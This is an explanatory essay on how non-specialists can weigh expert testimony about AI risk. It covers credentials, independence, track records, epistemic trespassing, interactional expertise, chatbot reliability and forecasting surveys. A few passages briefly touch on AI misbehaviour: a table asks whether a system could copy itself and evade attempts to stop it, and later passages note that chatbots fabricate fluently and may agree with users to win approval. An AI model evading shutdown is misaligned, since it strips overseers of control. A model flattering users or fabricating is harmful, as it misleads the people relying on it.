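Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives the example of an opponent of evolution who says that there are no transitional fossils. When a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, the opponent just repeats the claim. Even someone who knows nothing about whales can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

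The same test works on some arguments about AI. A writer might keep citing Turner's theorem as proof that AI will seek power, without mentioning that the paper itself denies this. Another might keep citing the no-free-lunch theorem against superintelligence, without answering the objection that the real world is not an average of all possible worlds.

The test catches only crude cases, though. If Anderson's opponent of evolution had replied that two of the fossils were reptiles, the reply would have been false, but a novice could not have faulted its form. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, adds that a well-prepared debater will outshine an expert who debates badly. Often there is also no rival expert to compare. At Soares's Harvard talk, for example, no AI researcher who disagreed with him was on stage to reply.

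Prindle Institute's *Black-Box Expertise and AI Discourse* uses the term "black-box expertise" for cases where experts give a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. One example is the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion to the global economy, for which the firm cited its own private database and more than 100 unnamed experts. Another is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a "50/50" chance of catastrophe soon after AI reaches human level. This example is a little unfair to Christiano because he has written at length about how people could lose control of AI, but a novice who hears only the number has no argument to assess.

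### When agreement adds evidence

Suppose a non-specialist thinks a claim about AI is as likely to be true as false, and asks an expert who is right about such claims 80 per cent of the time. The expert is four times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false, so an endorsement raises the odds that it is true from even to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same view, the odds multiply by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

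If the second expert simply copies the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent, because the copier would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. In general, once the first expert has endorsed the claim,

new odds = old odds × P(second agrees if true) / P(second agrees if false)

| How often the second expert copies the first | Probability that the claim is true after both endorse it |
|---|---|
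| Never | 94% |
| Half the time | 86% |
| Nine times in ten | 81% |
| Always | 80% |

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence to the guru's own opinion, however many of them there are. Three independent experts on one side therefore outweigh ten on the other who all copy one leader, by odds of 16 to 1 if the leader and the three experts are each right 80 per cent of the time. A follower's agreement does add evidence if the follower examined the leader's reasons and was ready to reject them.

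Many writers have repeated Compton's supposed odds of setting fire to the atmosphere, but they all seem to depend on one magazine article. Agreement within a group of experts about AI risk is harder to trace, and it partly reflects who joined the group. Most people who study the risk full time chose to because it already worried them, and people who thought AI would probably kill everyone were less likely to choose a career building it.

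*How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, by the journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), describes three conditions the philosopher Boaz Miller set for trusting a consensus. The experts should share standards of evidence, have several lines of evidence, and come from varied social backgrounds. Non-specialists can check the last two to some extent, for instance by seeing whether the people who agree all cite the same experiment or all work for a few companies.

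Anderson advises accepting a consensus of trustworthy experts and suspending judgment until there is one. She easily established the consensus on climate change through Wikipedia, which led her to a 2004 survey of research papers. Three quarters of the papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, and none rejected it. Experts on AI risk are nowhere near such agreement. A citizen can suspend judgment about AI risk, but a government that delays regulation until experts agree has in effect chosen not to regulate for now.

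### Credentials and Geoffrey Hinton

Goldman treats degrees and prizes as a record of what other experts think of someone. Anderson uses such credentials to rank people. Laypeople are at the bottom, scientists from other fields are a little higher, and active researchers in the field are well above both. The field's leaders, including winners of major awards such as the Nobel Prize, are at the top.

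Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that people could lose control of AI, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems. He belongs at the top of Anderson's hierarchy on how such networks learn, but someone who knows only that he won a physics prize might take him for a physicist commenting on another field.

Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize is much weaker evidence for his forecasts of what AI will do to society, which the Nobel committee did not assess, than for his scientific ability. Comparing credentials also doesn't help a novice choose between Hinton and his most prominent opponents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks fears of human extinction are badly exaggerated.

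Anderson also asks whether experts are honest and whether they answer to their peers. Quoting opponents out of context, picking only convenient data, and announcing ideas to the press before submitting them to other experts all count against them. The last test is hard to apply to AI, because companies and their critics both publish much of their work on their own websites without peer review. Applying it strictly would mean distrusting much good research along with the bad.

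### Experts with something to gain

In a 1999 study that Goldman cites, researchers compared reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs. But a novice who knew only the source of a report's funding would have good reason to discount a favourable report funded by a drug company.

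The leaders of AI companies are especially hard to judge as experts. They see unpublished results and know what their systems can do, but they also own shares in the companies and need investors. Suppose a chief executive would call a system safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe, and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. A listener who was 50 per cent confident that the system was safe should become only 54 per cent confident after hearing the executive call it safe. If the executive admits that it is unsafe, the listener's confidence that it is unsafe should rise from 50 to 80 per cent, because the executive is four times as likely to say this when it is true.

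That reasoning requires knowing which statements go against the speaker's interest, and this is often unclear with AI. When Amodei predicts that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, he may be inviting regulation, but he is also telling investors that his product is very powerful. Huang dismisses talk of job losses, which suits a company that sells chips to AI developers. A listener can discount both statements somewhat without concluding that either is false.

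Critics of the industry have interests too. Some sell books, and others depend on donors who worry about AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. That removed one reason to doubt him, though he still has a reputation to protect, like every public figure.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Most people today cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't, and a novice can recognise this without learning any astronomy.

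Hinton's record is mixed. He was right to work on neural networks for decades while many researchers thought they were a dead end. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists. This suggests he is more reliable on what neural networks can learn than on how soon they will replace a profession.

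Nobody can build this kind of record by predicting human extinction, because no one would be left to check a correct prediction. People who say that AI is safe appear to be right every year until a catastrophe happens. This is weak evidence against people who expect disaster only from systems far more capable than today's, because they also predicted that the earlier years would be safe.

Outsiders can more easily check forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but forecasters often revise them before the date arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario "AI 2027", did so repeatedly in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for a milestone called the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers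 than stop using AI to write software. In its next update, the group moved its dates slightly earlier and reported feeling "somewhat more confident".

Kokotajlo moved his date by more than a year. This shows that he responds to evidence, which Anderson would count in his favour. It also shows that his earlier date was less reliable than it looked, or at least that he now thinks so. The revision cannot be judged a success or a failure until the outcome is known. If the Automated Coder arrives in mid 2028, the revised date will have been right, but if it arrives in late 2029, the earlier one will have been better.

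One large revision does not prove that a forecaster was careless. Suppose someone gives an event a 20 per cent chance and later raises it to 60. If the person's probabilities are accurate on average, this should happen in at most one case in three, because a 60 per cent chance in a third of cases already accounts for the original 20 per cent. A single rise of this size is therefore not surprising, but if most of the person's forecasts rose this much, the early figures must have been too low.

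To judge a forecaster fairly, a reader needs all the old forecasts with their dates. Otherwise, someone who keeps revising until the last moment will always seem to have been right. Forecasting tournaments avoid this by scoring everyone on the same questions. Outsiders also need to be able to see the outcome, as they can with an eclipse. They may not be able to tell when a company has reached the Automated Coder milestone, because it might do so without dismissing anyone or announcing what it would rather do.

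### Epistemic trespassing

An expert's good record in one field may also lead people to trust that expert in another. The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested high doses and did not find the promised effects, he accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

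In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks competence. Such a trespasser lacks the field's evidence, its skills or both. Ballantyne objects to experts holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their investigating those questions.

Trespassing is easiest to miss on questions that belong to several fields, which Ballantyne calls hybridized questions. One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, which requires evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe is at least as hybridized.

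| Part of the question | Fields with relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| How soon will AI surpass people at most tasks? | Machine learning, forecasting |
| Will training give a system the goals its developers intend? | Machine learning, psychology |
| Could a system copy itself and evade attempts to stop it? | Computer security |
| Will competition lead companies to neglect safety? | Economics, political science |
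| Could AI help someone make a biological weapon? | Biology, security studies |

Nobody is an expert in all of these subjects. By Ballantyne's standard, Hinton would be trespassing if he made confident claims about the economics of competition, and an economist who dismissed his worries might be trespassing on machine learning. Almost everyone who confidently answers the whole question is trespassing on some subject, whichever answer they give.

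Experts accused of trespassing on another field might reply that the field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed. In one study he cites, experimenters asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three quarters gave a number, and one child explained that adding was the kind of thing to do in such problems.

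Skills do sometimes carry over. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, some of them after learning how water bends light. When the experimenters moved the target to a different depth, those boys needed fewer shots than the others. The lesson helped because the same principle applied at both depths, much as Fisher could reuse the heat equation for genes.

An expert can also stay within their field by making a conditional claim. Restrepo can work out what would happen to wages if computing could do all valuable work, without knowing whether or when it will. Hinton could say that he knows of no reliable way to control a system much cleverer than people, and leave others to judge whether governments would allow such a system. These claims are less dramatic than a single probability of doom, but they stay closer to what the speaker knows.

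Ballantyne also suggests working with someone from the missing field. Nick Brown did this to examine the positivity ratio, but so had Fredrickson, who relied on Losada for the mathematics. A novice still has to choose a collaborator without knowing the field. One way to get better at this is to acquire interactional expertise, which means learning the field's language well enough to question its researchers.

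### When outsiders are useful

Comparing experts who speak outside their field to trespassers is too suspicious when fields overlap. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the blood specialist in charge of the patient rejects the advice because the patient cannot absorb enough food to recover from the procedure. The blood specialist has overruled an expert on cancer, but did so using knowledge that the decision required. A computer security researcher who disputes a machine learning researcher's claim that an AI system cannot escape is in a similar position. An evolutionary biologist who makes a claim about the same system's software is further outside their own field.

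Outsiders can also solve problems that insiders cannot. The drug company Eli Lilly once posted online 21 problems that its chemists could not solve, and outsiders solved just over a third of them. One solver was a lawyer. The company did not have to trust the lawyer's knowledge of chemistry, because its own chemists could check the solution.

Noah Smith, the economics blogger who defended the idea of plentiful jobs, makes a broader objection in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*. He asks who decides a field's boundaries. He argues that experts are, in practice, mostly people whom other experts in the group accept, and that a group can claim a subject without real knowledge of it, which he calls "epistemic squatting". His examples include a school of economists whose members won Nobel Prizes, although he thinks their models bore little resemblance to reality.

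Smith also lists outsiders who were right. The mathematician John von Neumann made important contributions to economics, and the physicist Richard Feynman helped to explain the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks against official advice, which health authorities later changed. A blanket rule against outsiders would mean losing contributions like these. But Smith's examples of outsiders who were right, like Pauling and the others who were wrong, are famous cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often outsiders are right.

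Like the lawyer who helped Eli Lilly, many of the successful outsiders produced work that other people could check. Economists could read von Neumann's proofs, and Feynman showed on television that a piece of the shuttle's rubber seal lost its spring in iced water. Their lack of credentials mattered little once the evidence was public, but it matters much more when a speaker asks the audience to accept a conclusion on trust, as Pauling did with patients who could not run clinical trials.

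Smith's question about boundaries also applies to AI risk. Specialists in AI risk have thought about the whole problem for longer than most computer scientists or economists. They may have become experts in a new combined field, or may be squatters who mainly cite one another. Outsiders such as Thorstad have helped to test this by examining particular arguments, some of which turned out to be weaker than their supporters had assumed.

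### Whether novices can use the criteria

Levy doubts that Goldman's and Anderson's criteria can help novices choose between experts. To use them well, a novice must judge whether experts are independent enough, whether their funding distorts their work and whether their past successes are relevant. Levy argues that these judgments take expertise. For example, scientists rely on one another's results, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. A novice who decides such questions alone is doing the same thing as an epistemic trespasser, but with even less knowledge.

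Levy thinks people use the criteria mainly to extend trust they already have. A reader who trusts AI safety researchers will see a company's reassurances as self-serving, and one who trusts the company will see the researchers as a closed group that rewards alarm. Both have checked for bias, and checking again is unlikely to change either one's mind. Levy would prefer to improve the signs people rely on, for instance by giving reliable news sources a wider reach.

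This is a strong objection to relying on credentials, agreement or interests when both sides can point to some, but it is weaker against track records. Levy argues that disputes end soon when anyone can see who was right, so track records don't help in the disputes that persist. That argument fits an old dispute like the one over climate change better than it fits AI, where new predictions can be checked every year. For example, people without training in AI could see in 2021 that hospitals still employed radiologists.

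## People who can talk with both sciences, and whether chatbots count

A track record is little help in deciding whether a theorem's conditions hold for AI. For that, a committee or journalist needs an adviser who can question specialists in both the source science and AI, and understand their answers. The adviser does not need to be able to do the work of either field.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, of Cardiff University, call the ability to do a field's work contributory expertise. Interactional expertise is fluency in the field's language without the ability to do its work, and people gain it by talking at length with practitioners. Collins (2016) points out in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that managers of large scientific projects rely heavily on interactional expertise, because they have to choose between technologies they do not build themselves. So do peer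 reviewers, who have rarely done the particular work they judge.

Collins based the idea on his own experience. In 1972 he began interviewing physicists who were searching for gravitational waves, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences. He could not do their calculations or build their equipment, but he found he could argue with them about physics.

*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, about its planned detectors with four-kilometre arms. Barish said that a prototype with 40-metre arms had already shown that noise could be kept low enough, and that the extra length would provide the remaining improvement in sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", which the large detectors would need to get enough light. It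 had not, and Barish agreed that the new arrangement could introduce new noise, though he considered this a technical problem, not a fundamental one. Barish was making a transfer claim, from a small detector to a large one, and Collins had found a condition that differed between them.

### Why reading is not enough

Specialists use some of their knowledge long before it appears in print. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of an early type of gas laser. Scientists who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put a heavy component on the bench, which made one wire too long for the laser to work. Those who had spent time with a successful group kept the wire short by copying the group's habit of mounting the component upside down above the laser, even if they didn't know why it mattered.

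Readers also cannot tell from a paper how seriously specialists take it. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to gravitational waves that he believed he had detected years earlier. When Collins asked physicists in the field about it, he found that they had stopped trusting Weber's claims and that he was the only person who had read the paper.

An adviser who does not know which papers a field ignores cannot tell a committee whether an argument is new or whether specialists rejected it long ago. Specialists can still be wrong to ignore a paper. One physicist admitted the risk of "missing an unknown Einstein" when Collins asked physicists about another fringe paper.

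### The imitation games

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a game that Alan Turing adapted in 1950 for his test of machine intelligence. A judge from some group sends written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the pretender has shown some fluency in the group's language.

Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, expected people to be good at imitating a group they had talked with all their lives. They tested this with colour-blind people and with people who have perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. Colour-blind people live among people who see colours, and judges could not tell the two apart. Few people without perfect pitch have spent much time with those who have it, and judges could spot them when they pretended to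 have it. In a later version, blind people passed as sighted more successfully than sighted people passed as blind, by 86 per cent to 13.

Collins also took the test. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) reports that a physicist in the field set seven questions, which Collins and a second physicist in the field answered. Nine more physicists in the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one was from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and two thought that Collins was the physicist. The blog post *Faking versus making* overstates the result, saying that all but one of the judges chose Collins.

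In 2015, after some years of less contact with the field, Collins tried a harder version with eight new questions. This time astronomers and astrophysicists from the gravitational-wave physicists' department also answered, as did two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, for a maximum of 32. The table shows the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by other social scientists |
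|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists put Collins close to their own colleagues and well above scientists who worked in the same building. The social scientists in the last column gave everyone about the same mark. Collins also asked two physicists from another university who didn't work on gravitational waves to mark the answers. One gave marks that were close to random. People outside a field, including other scientists, may therefore be unable to recognise fluency in it.

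The exercise also showed Collins that his knowledge was out of date. He had marked the physicists down on a question about underground detectors because he thought they were built mainly to escape disturbances from moving air. Physicists had accepted that view ten years earlier but had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more.

### What passing a written test shows

Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and Evans, objects that the games ban mathematical questions. Collins and Evans defend the ban by saying that physicists do little mathematics in meetings or when refereeing papers, but a gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. To referee a paper on gravitational waves, the reviewer would trust a physicist from another field over a sociologist who had passed the game. The 2015 scores do not settle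 this, because the questions did not require the calculations a referee might want to check.

The objection is serious for arguments that borrow a theorem. Sewall Wright exposed Fisher's factor-of-two error by working out the answer independently, and someone who could only talk fluently about genetics would probably have missed it. A committee relying on a new proof needs someone who can check it and someone who can discuss what it means for AI.

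Rodrigo Ribeiro, who helped run the early games, and F. P. A. Lima later argued that the results depend on the judges as well as the pretenders. For example, colour-blind people know that others wrongly think they read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so a colour-blind judge can use this mistake to catch a pretender. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, accept that the judge matters. They reply that a colour-blind judge learned what other people believe by talking to them, which is also interactional expertise, and that a pretender still has to give plausible answers.

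Ribeiro and Lima also think that deep understanding requires contact with the practice itself. Collins visited many detectors, so his case cannot rule this out. The experiment with blind people is better evidence that talk can be enough. One blind participant, asked how accurately people can judge where a tennis ball lands, answered convincingly that nobody could see a gap of one millimetre. But the blind participants could see in early childhood, and Collins and Evans concede that it is very hard to prove that anyone learned a practice from talk alone.

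A pass therefore shows that specialists found little wrong with a few answers that involved no mathematics. That is useful evidence about an adviser, but it does not show that the adviser will judge a disputed question correctly.

### Finding someone fluent in both fields

A borrowed argument can go wrong in the source science, in its account of AI, or in the step between them. Fadli's "Second Law of Intelligence" went wrong at that last step, because training does not meet the conditions under which entropy must rise. A physicist would know the conditions and an AI researcher would know how training works, but someone who can follow discussions in both fields is most likely to notice the mismatch.

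The best candidates have spent years working with specialists in both fields. A committee or journalist could look for people who have written papers with both or regularly take part in both fields' meetings. A popular book about the two subjects is weaker evidence, because its author may have learned about one of them only from reading.

Collins and Evans suggest asking how long a candidate has spent among the specialists and whether the candidate knows which publications those specialists consider credible. A committee could ask the candidate to name a respectable-looking paper that specialists ignore and explain why they ignore it, then check the answer with two specialists separately. It could also run a small imitation game, but specialists would have to mark the answers. Collins's experience with underground detectors suggests also asking how recently the candidate was in regular contact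 with each field.

Strong feelings and a large personal stake do not amount to interactional expertise. Collins and Evans give the example of parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. These parents had watched the symptoms appear, but most had no contact with the researchers and could not tell which papers to take seriously. Similarly, people can care a great deal about AI risk without understanding how developers train AI systems.

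Long contact with a field can also make an adviser less independent. Collins writes that he came to like the physicists and their project. Someone who has spent ten years among AI safety researchers or AI company staff may have absorbed their opinions along with their language. The committee should ask about each adviser's jobs, funding and friendships, and might choose two advisers who learned about AI in different places.

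Often nobody suitable exists, especially when the source science is far from computing. A committee can then pair a specialist from each field, much as Nick Brown did when he recruited a psychologist and a physicist to examine the positivity ratio. It could ask the source scientist what conditions the borrowed result depends on, and ask the AI researcher whether AI systems meet each one. Each specialist should then explain the other's answer until the other accepts the explanation. An economist and an AI engineer discussing comparative advantage, for example, might still disagree about how much it matters that companies can copy AI systems quickly, but the committee would know which point needs more work.

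### Collins's case against chatbots

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned from far more text about both sciences than anyone could read, and they answer questions at any hour. But Collins thinks they lack what makes an interactional expert useful. He and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist, argue that the models learn from written text, while specialists decide what to take seriously largely through conversation in small groups that the models cannot join. A model might still learn from the written record that physicists ignore certain journals. But specialists' views of a new idea take time to appear in print, so a model is least reliable on the newest research.

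This argument may be weaker for AI than for gravitational-wave physics, because AI researchers have many of their disputes on public forums and blogs. Collins and Thorne also imagine placing a model in a group of specialists so it could learn from their talk, though they think it would still lack the broad apprenticeship that physicists go through first.

They also make the stronger claim that models seem to grow cleverer mainly because people write down more answers or correct the models by hand, and that models are good at searching the literature but not at original thought. This looks out of date, since general-purpose models that design new proteins are doing more than looking up answers. But a model can be capable of original work and still not know which papers specialists have quietly dismissed.

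Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, also complains that chatbots produce fabrications as fluently as facts. This makes the imitation game a poor test of chatbots. A person who passes has usually spent years among specialists and so has probably also learned whom those specialists trust, while a chatbot that gives the same answers may have learned only how such answers are worded.

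The risk grows when a chatbot's user knows neither field. The abstract of a University of Queensland talk warns that people who are good at writing prompts can fool themselves and others into treating the output as expert testimony. A physicist who confidently presents a chatbot's economic argument is still arguing outside their expertise.

### How well models judge research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge research in AI safety. Their test, TASTE, has 92 pairs of research proposals, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and the test uses only judgments in which they reported strong confidence.

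The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Random guessing would agree on about half, and a human expert on an estimated 77 per cent. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would do at least as well as the model about one time in 25.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, so a model with better judgment would lose marks. It also does not include borrowed arguments. But deciding which proposal is more promising is similar to deciding whether a result from economics applies to AI, because nobody can look up either answer or check it with a calculation. The results give no reason to trust a chatbot's verdict on such a question over a good human adviser's.

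### Why 241 models agreed

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. AI researchers had answered the same question in a 2023 survey.

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
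| Range of the middle 90 per cent of answers | 3.5–15.8% | 0–70% |

The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models' did. A person who asked five chatbots would probably get a figure near 10 per cent from most of them, and might therefore overestimate how much experts agree.

The models' agreement is weak evidence because the models, like the followers of Goldman's guru, did not reach their answers independently. They learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys of experts, and developers adjust them in similar ways. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18 per cent of their explanations.

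A formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The average of the n estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent estimates. Nobody can measure ρ here, because nobody knows the true risk. A narrow spread does not help either, since models that share an error will agree closely on a wrong figure.

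Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. This result is harder to explain as simple copying. The higher estimates may reflect a better understanding of the danger, or differences in how developers trained the models. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published figures out of the training data.

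### What a chatbot can usefully do

Chatbots are more reliable on questions that specialists have settled in print. When Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, all 18 correctly said no. The conditions of a well-known theorem are also settled and appear in any textbook on the subject. A non-specialist can ask a chatbot to list the conditions in plain words and name a textbook where each one appears, then look them up. Checking the list takes much less skill than compiling it. A chatbot can also explain technical terms and find published replies to an argument, as long as the reader checks what the sources say.

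Applying those conditions to AI is riskier. Collins and Thorne describe "overshadowing", in which a standard answer is so common in the training text that a model repeats it even when a small change to the question has made it wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that does not hide it. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door. If the doors were glass, the contestant could see the prize and choose it, and a model that still recommended switching would be showing overshadowing. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a variant known as the "Dumb Monty Hall problem", though models were solving it a year or so later.

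A borrowed argument often applies a familiar result where one of its conditions may no longer hold. Someone who asks a chatbot whether comparative advantage will protect wages may get the textbook answer about trade between two countries. It is safer to ask first what conditions the result depends on, and then for the best case that AI meets each one and the best case that it does not. It also helps to leave one's own opinion out of the question, since models trained for human approval may produce answers that agree with the user. A journalist can then take the list of conditions to an economist and an AI engineer, and focus the interviews on those that seem most doubtful.

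## What disagreement among experts tells an outsider

An economist and an AI engineer may still disagree after a journalist has taken them through every condition of a borrowed argument. The journalist cannot say who is right, but can find out whether they disagree about present facts, predictions, causes, the meaning of a word, or values. New data can settle a dispute about facts, but experts who accept the same data can still disagree about values.

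Sometimes experts only seem to disagree, because they are answering different questions. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71 per cent over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth of 18 per cent a year. The article calls this a 25-fold difference, but that compares a ten-year total with a yearly rate. Acemoglu's figure is about 0.07 per cent a year, which makes the gap about 250-fold. Much of the gap arises because the two economists asked different questions, so both could be right. Acemoglu estimated the effect of the tasks he thinks AI can profitably take over in the near term. Korinek, like Restrepo, worked out what would follow if AI could do nearly all human work.

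### A survey of economists, AI experts and forecasters

To compare experts fairly, researchers have to ask them all the same questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues did this for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

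Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 per cent.

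Participants then forecast the American economy, first using their overall view of AI progress and then assuming each scenario in turn. The table gives the median forecasts. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 per cent in January 2025.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Yearly growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, 2050 | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
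|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists expected AI to improve a great deal without changing growth much. They pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and that an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips could hold growth back. Even the growth they forecast if AI progresses rapidly is below the roughly 4 per cent a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

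Forecasts differed less between professions than between individuals. For growth up to 2030 under rapid progress, the four groups' medians ranged from 3.3 to 3.7 per cent, while the middle half of economists' forecasts ranged from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent. An outsider can therefore infer little about a forecast from knowing that the forecaster is an economist. The exception is long-run growth under rapid progress, which AI experts expected to be clearly faster than economists did.

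### Whether they disagree about AI or about the economy

Two economists may give different growth forecasts because they expect AI to advance at different speeds, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagreed mainly about the speed. Karger and colleagues tested this by identifying the sources of variance in economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, where variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread. About 84 per cent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 per cent from different views of what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and only 0.3 per cent from different views of how likely each level was.

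Readers can check this with rough arithmetic. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability between 6.7 and 20 per cent. Rapid progress raised their median growth forecast by 0.8 percentage points, so moving from the lower probability to the higher adds only about 0.1 points to expected growth. But even when the economists assumed the same scenario, the middle half of their growth forecasts spanned at least 0.7 points.

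The published calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides a large disagreement over which is likelier. The middle half of estimates for the chance of slow progress ran from 17 to 60 per cent. This disagreement matters little for growth, because the economists' median forecast was only 0.6 percentage points higher for moderate progress than for slow. Moving from 17 to 60 per cent would therefore lower expected growth by only about a quarter of a point.

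The result depends on the economists' belief that even rapid progress would have a modest effect. If rapid progress brought growth of 30 per cent a year, as some writers think possible, the same disagreement about its probability would change expected growth by almost four points, so speed would matter a great deal. Cunningham may therefore be right about the most extreme forecasters, whom Karger and colleagues admit their sample may have missed. People who assumed "rapid" progress may also have imagined different things, since many expected software to advance faster than robots.

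Another panel provides some support for the finding. In February 2026, its members rated rapid progress as more likely than the survey's participants had, but made similar economic forecasts.

### What "economists say" leaves out

The claim that economists expect AI to have little effect on growth rests on a median forecast that mostly reflects slow or moderate AI progress. Assuming rapid progress, the typical economist gave a one in ten chance that labour force participation would fall below about 45 per cent by 2050, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce. A government that planned only for the median would be unprepared for that outcome.

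It also helps to check who the surveyed economists were. The summary of the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calls them "leading economists", but only two of the 69 came from the pool of well-known economists, and 63 per cent had never published in one of the profession's top five journals. About 3 per cent of the experts contacted completed the survey. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which made little difference, but they could not adjust for any difference in opinion between people who took part and people who ignored the invitation. The label "AI experts" is also loose, since almost half of that group worked on policy.

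Even experts who agree on a forecast may disagree about what to do. The economists thought a government job guarantee would raise participation more than any of five other policies, yet only 13.7 per cent of them supported it, compared with 57.1 per cent of the public. The two groups made similar forecasts for the economy, so the gap in support probably has more to do with how they weigh costs and the role of government. Economists know more than laypeople about what a job guarantee would do, but they have no special authority on whether those effects are worth the cost.

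### Breaking arguments into premises

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement about AI risk in interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which has had many guests from AI. They used language models to summarise each guest's views, list the conclusions and the premises behind them, and label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that could not both be true. The researchers called a disagreement a "root" if it would remain after the two sides had settled their other differences.

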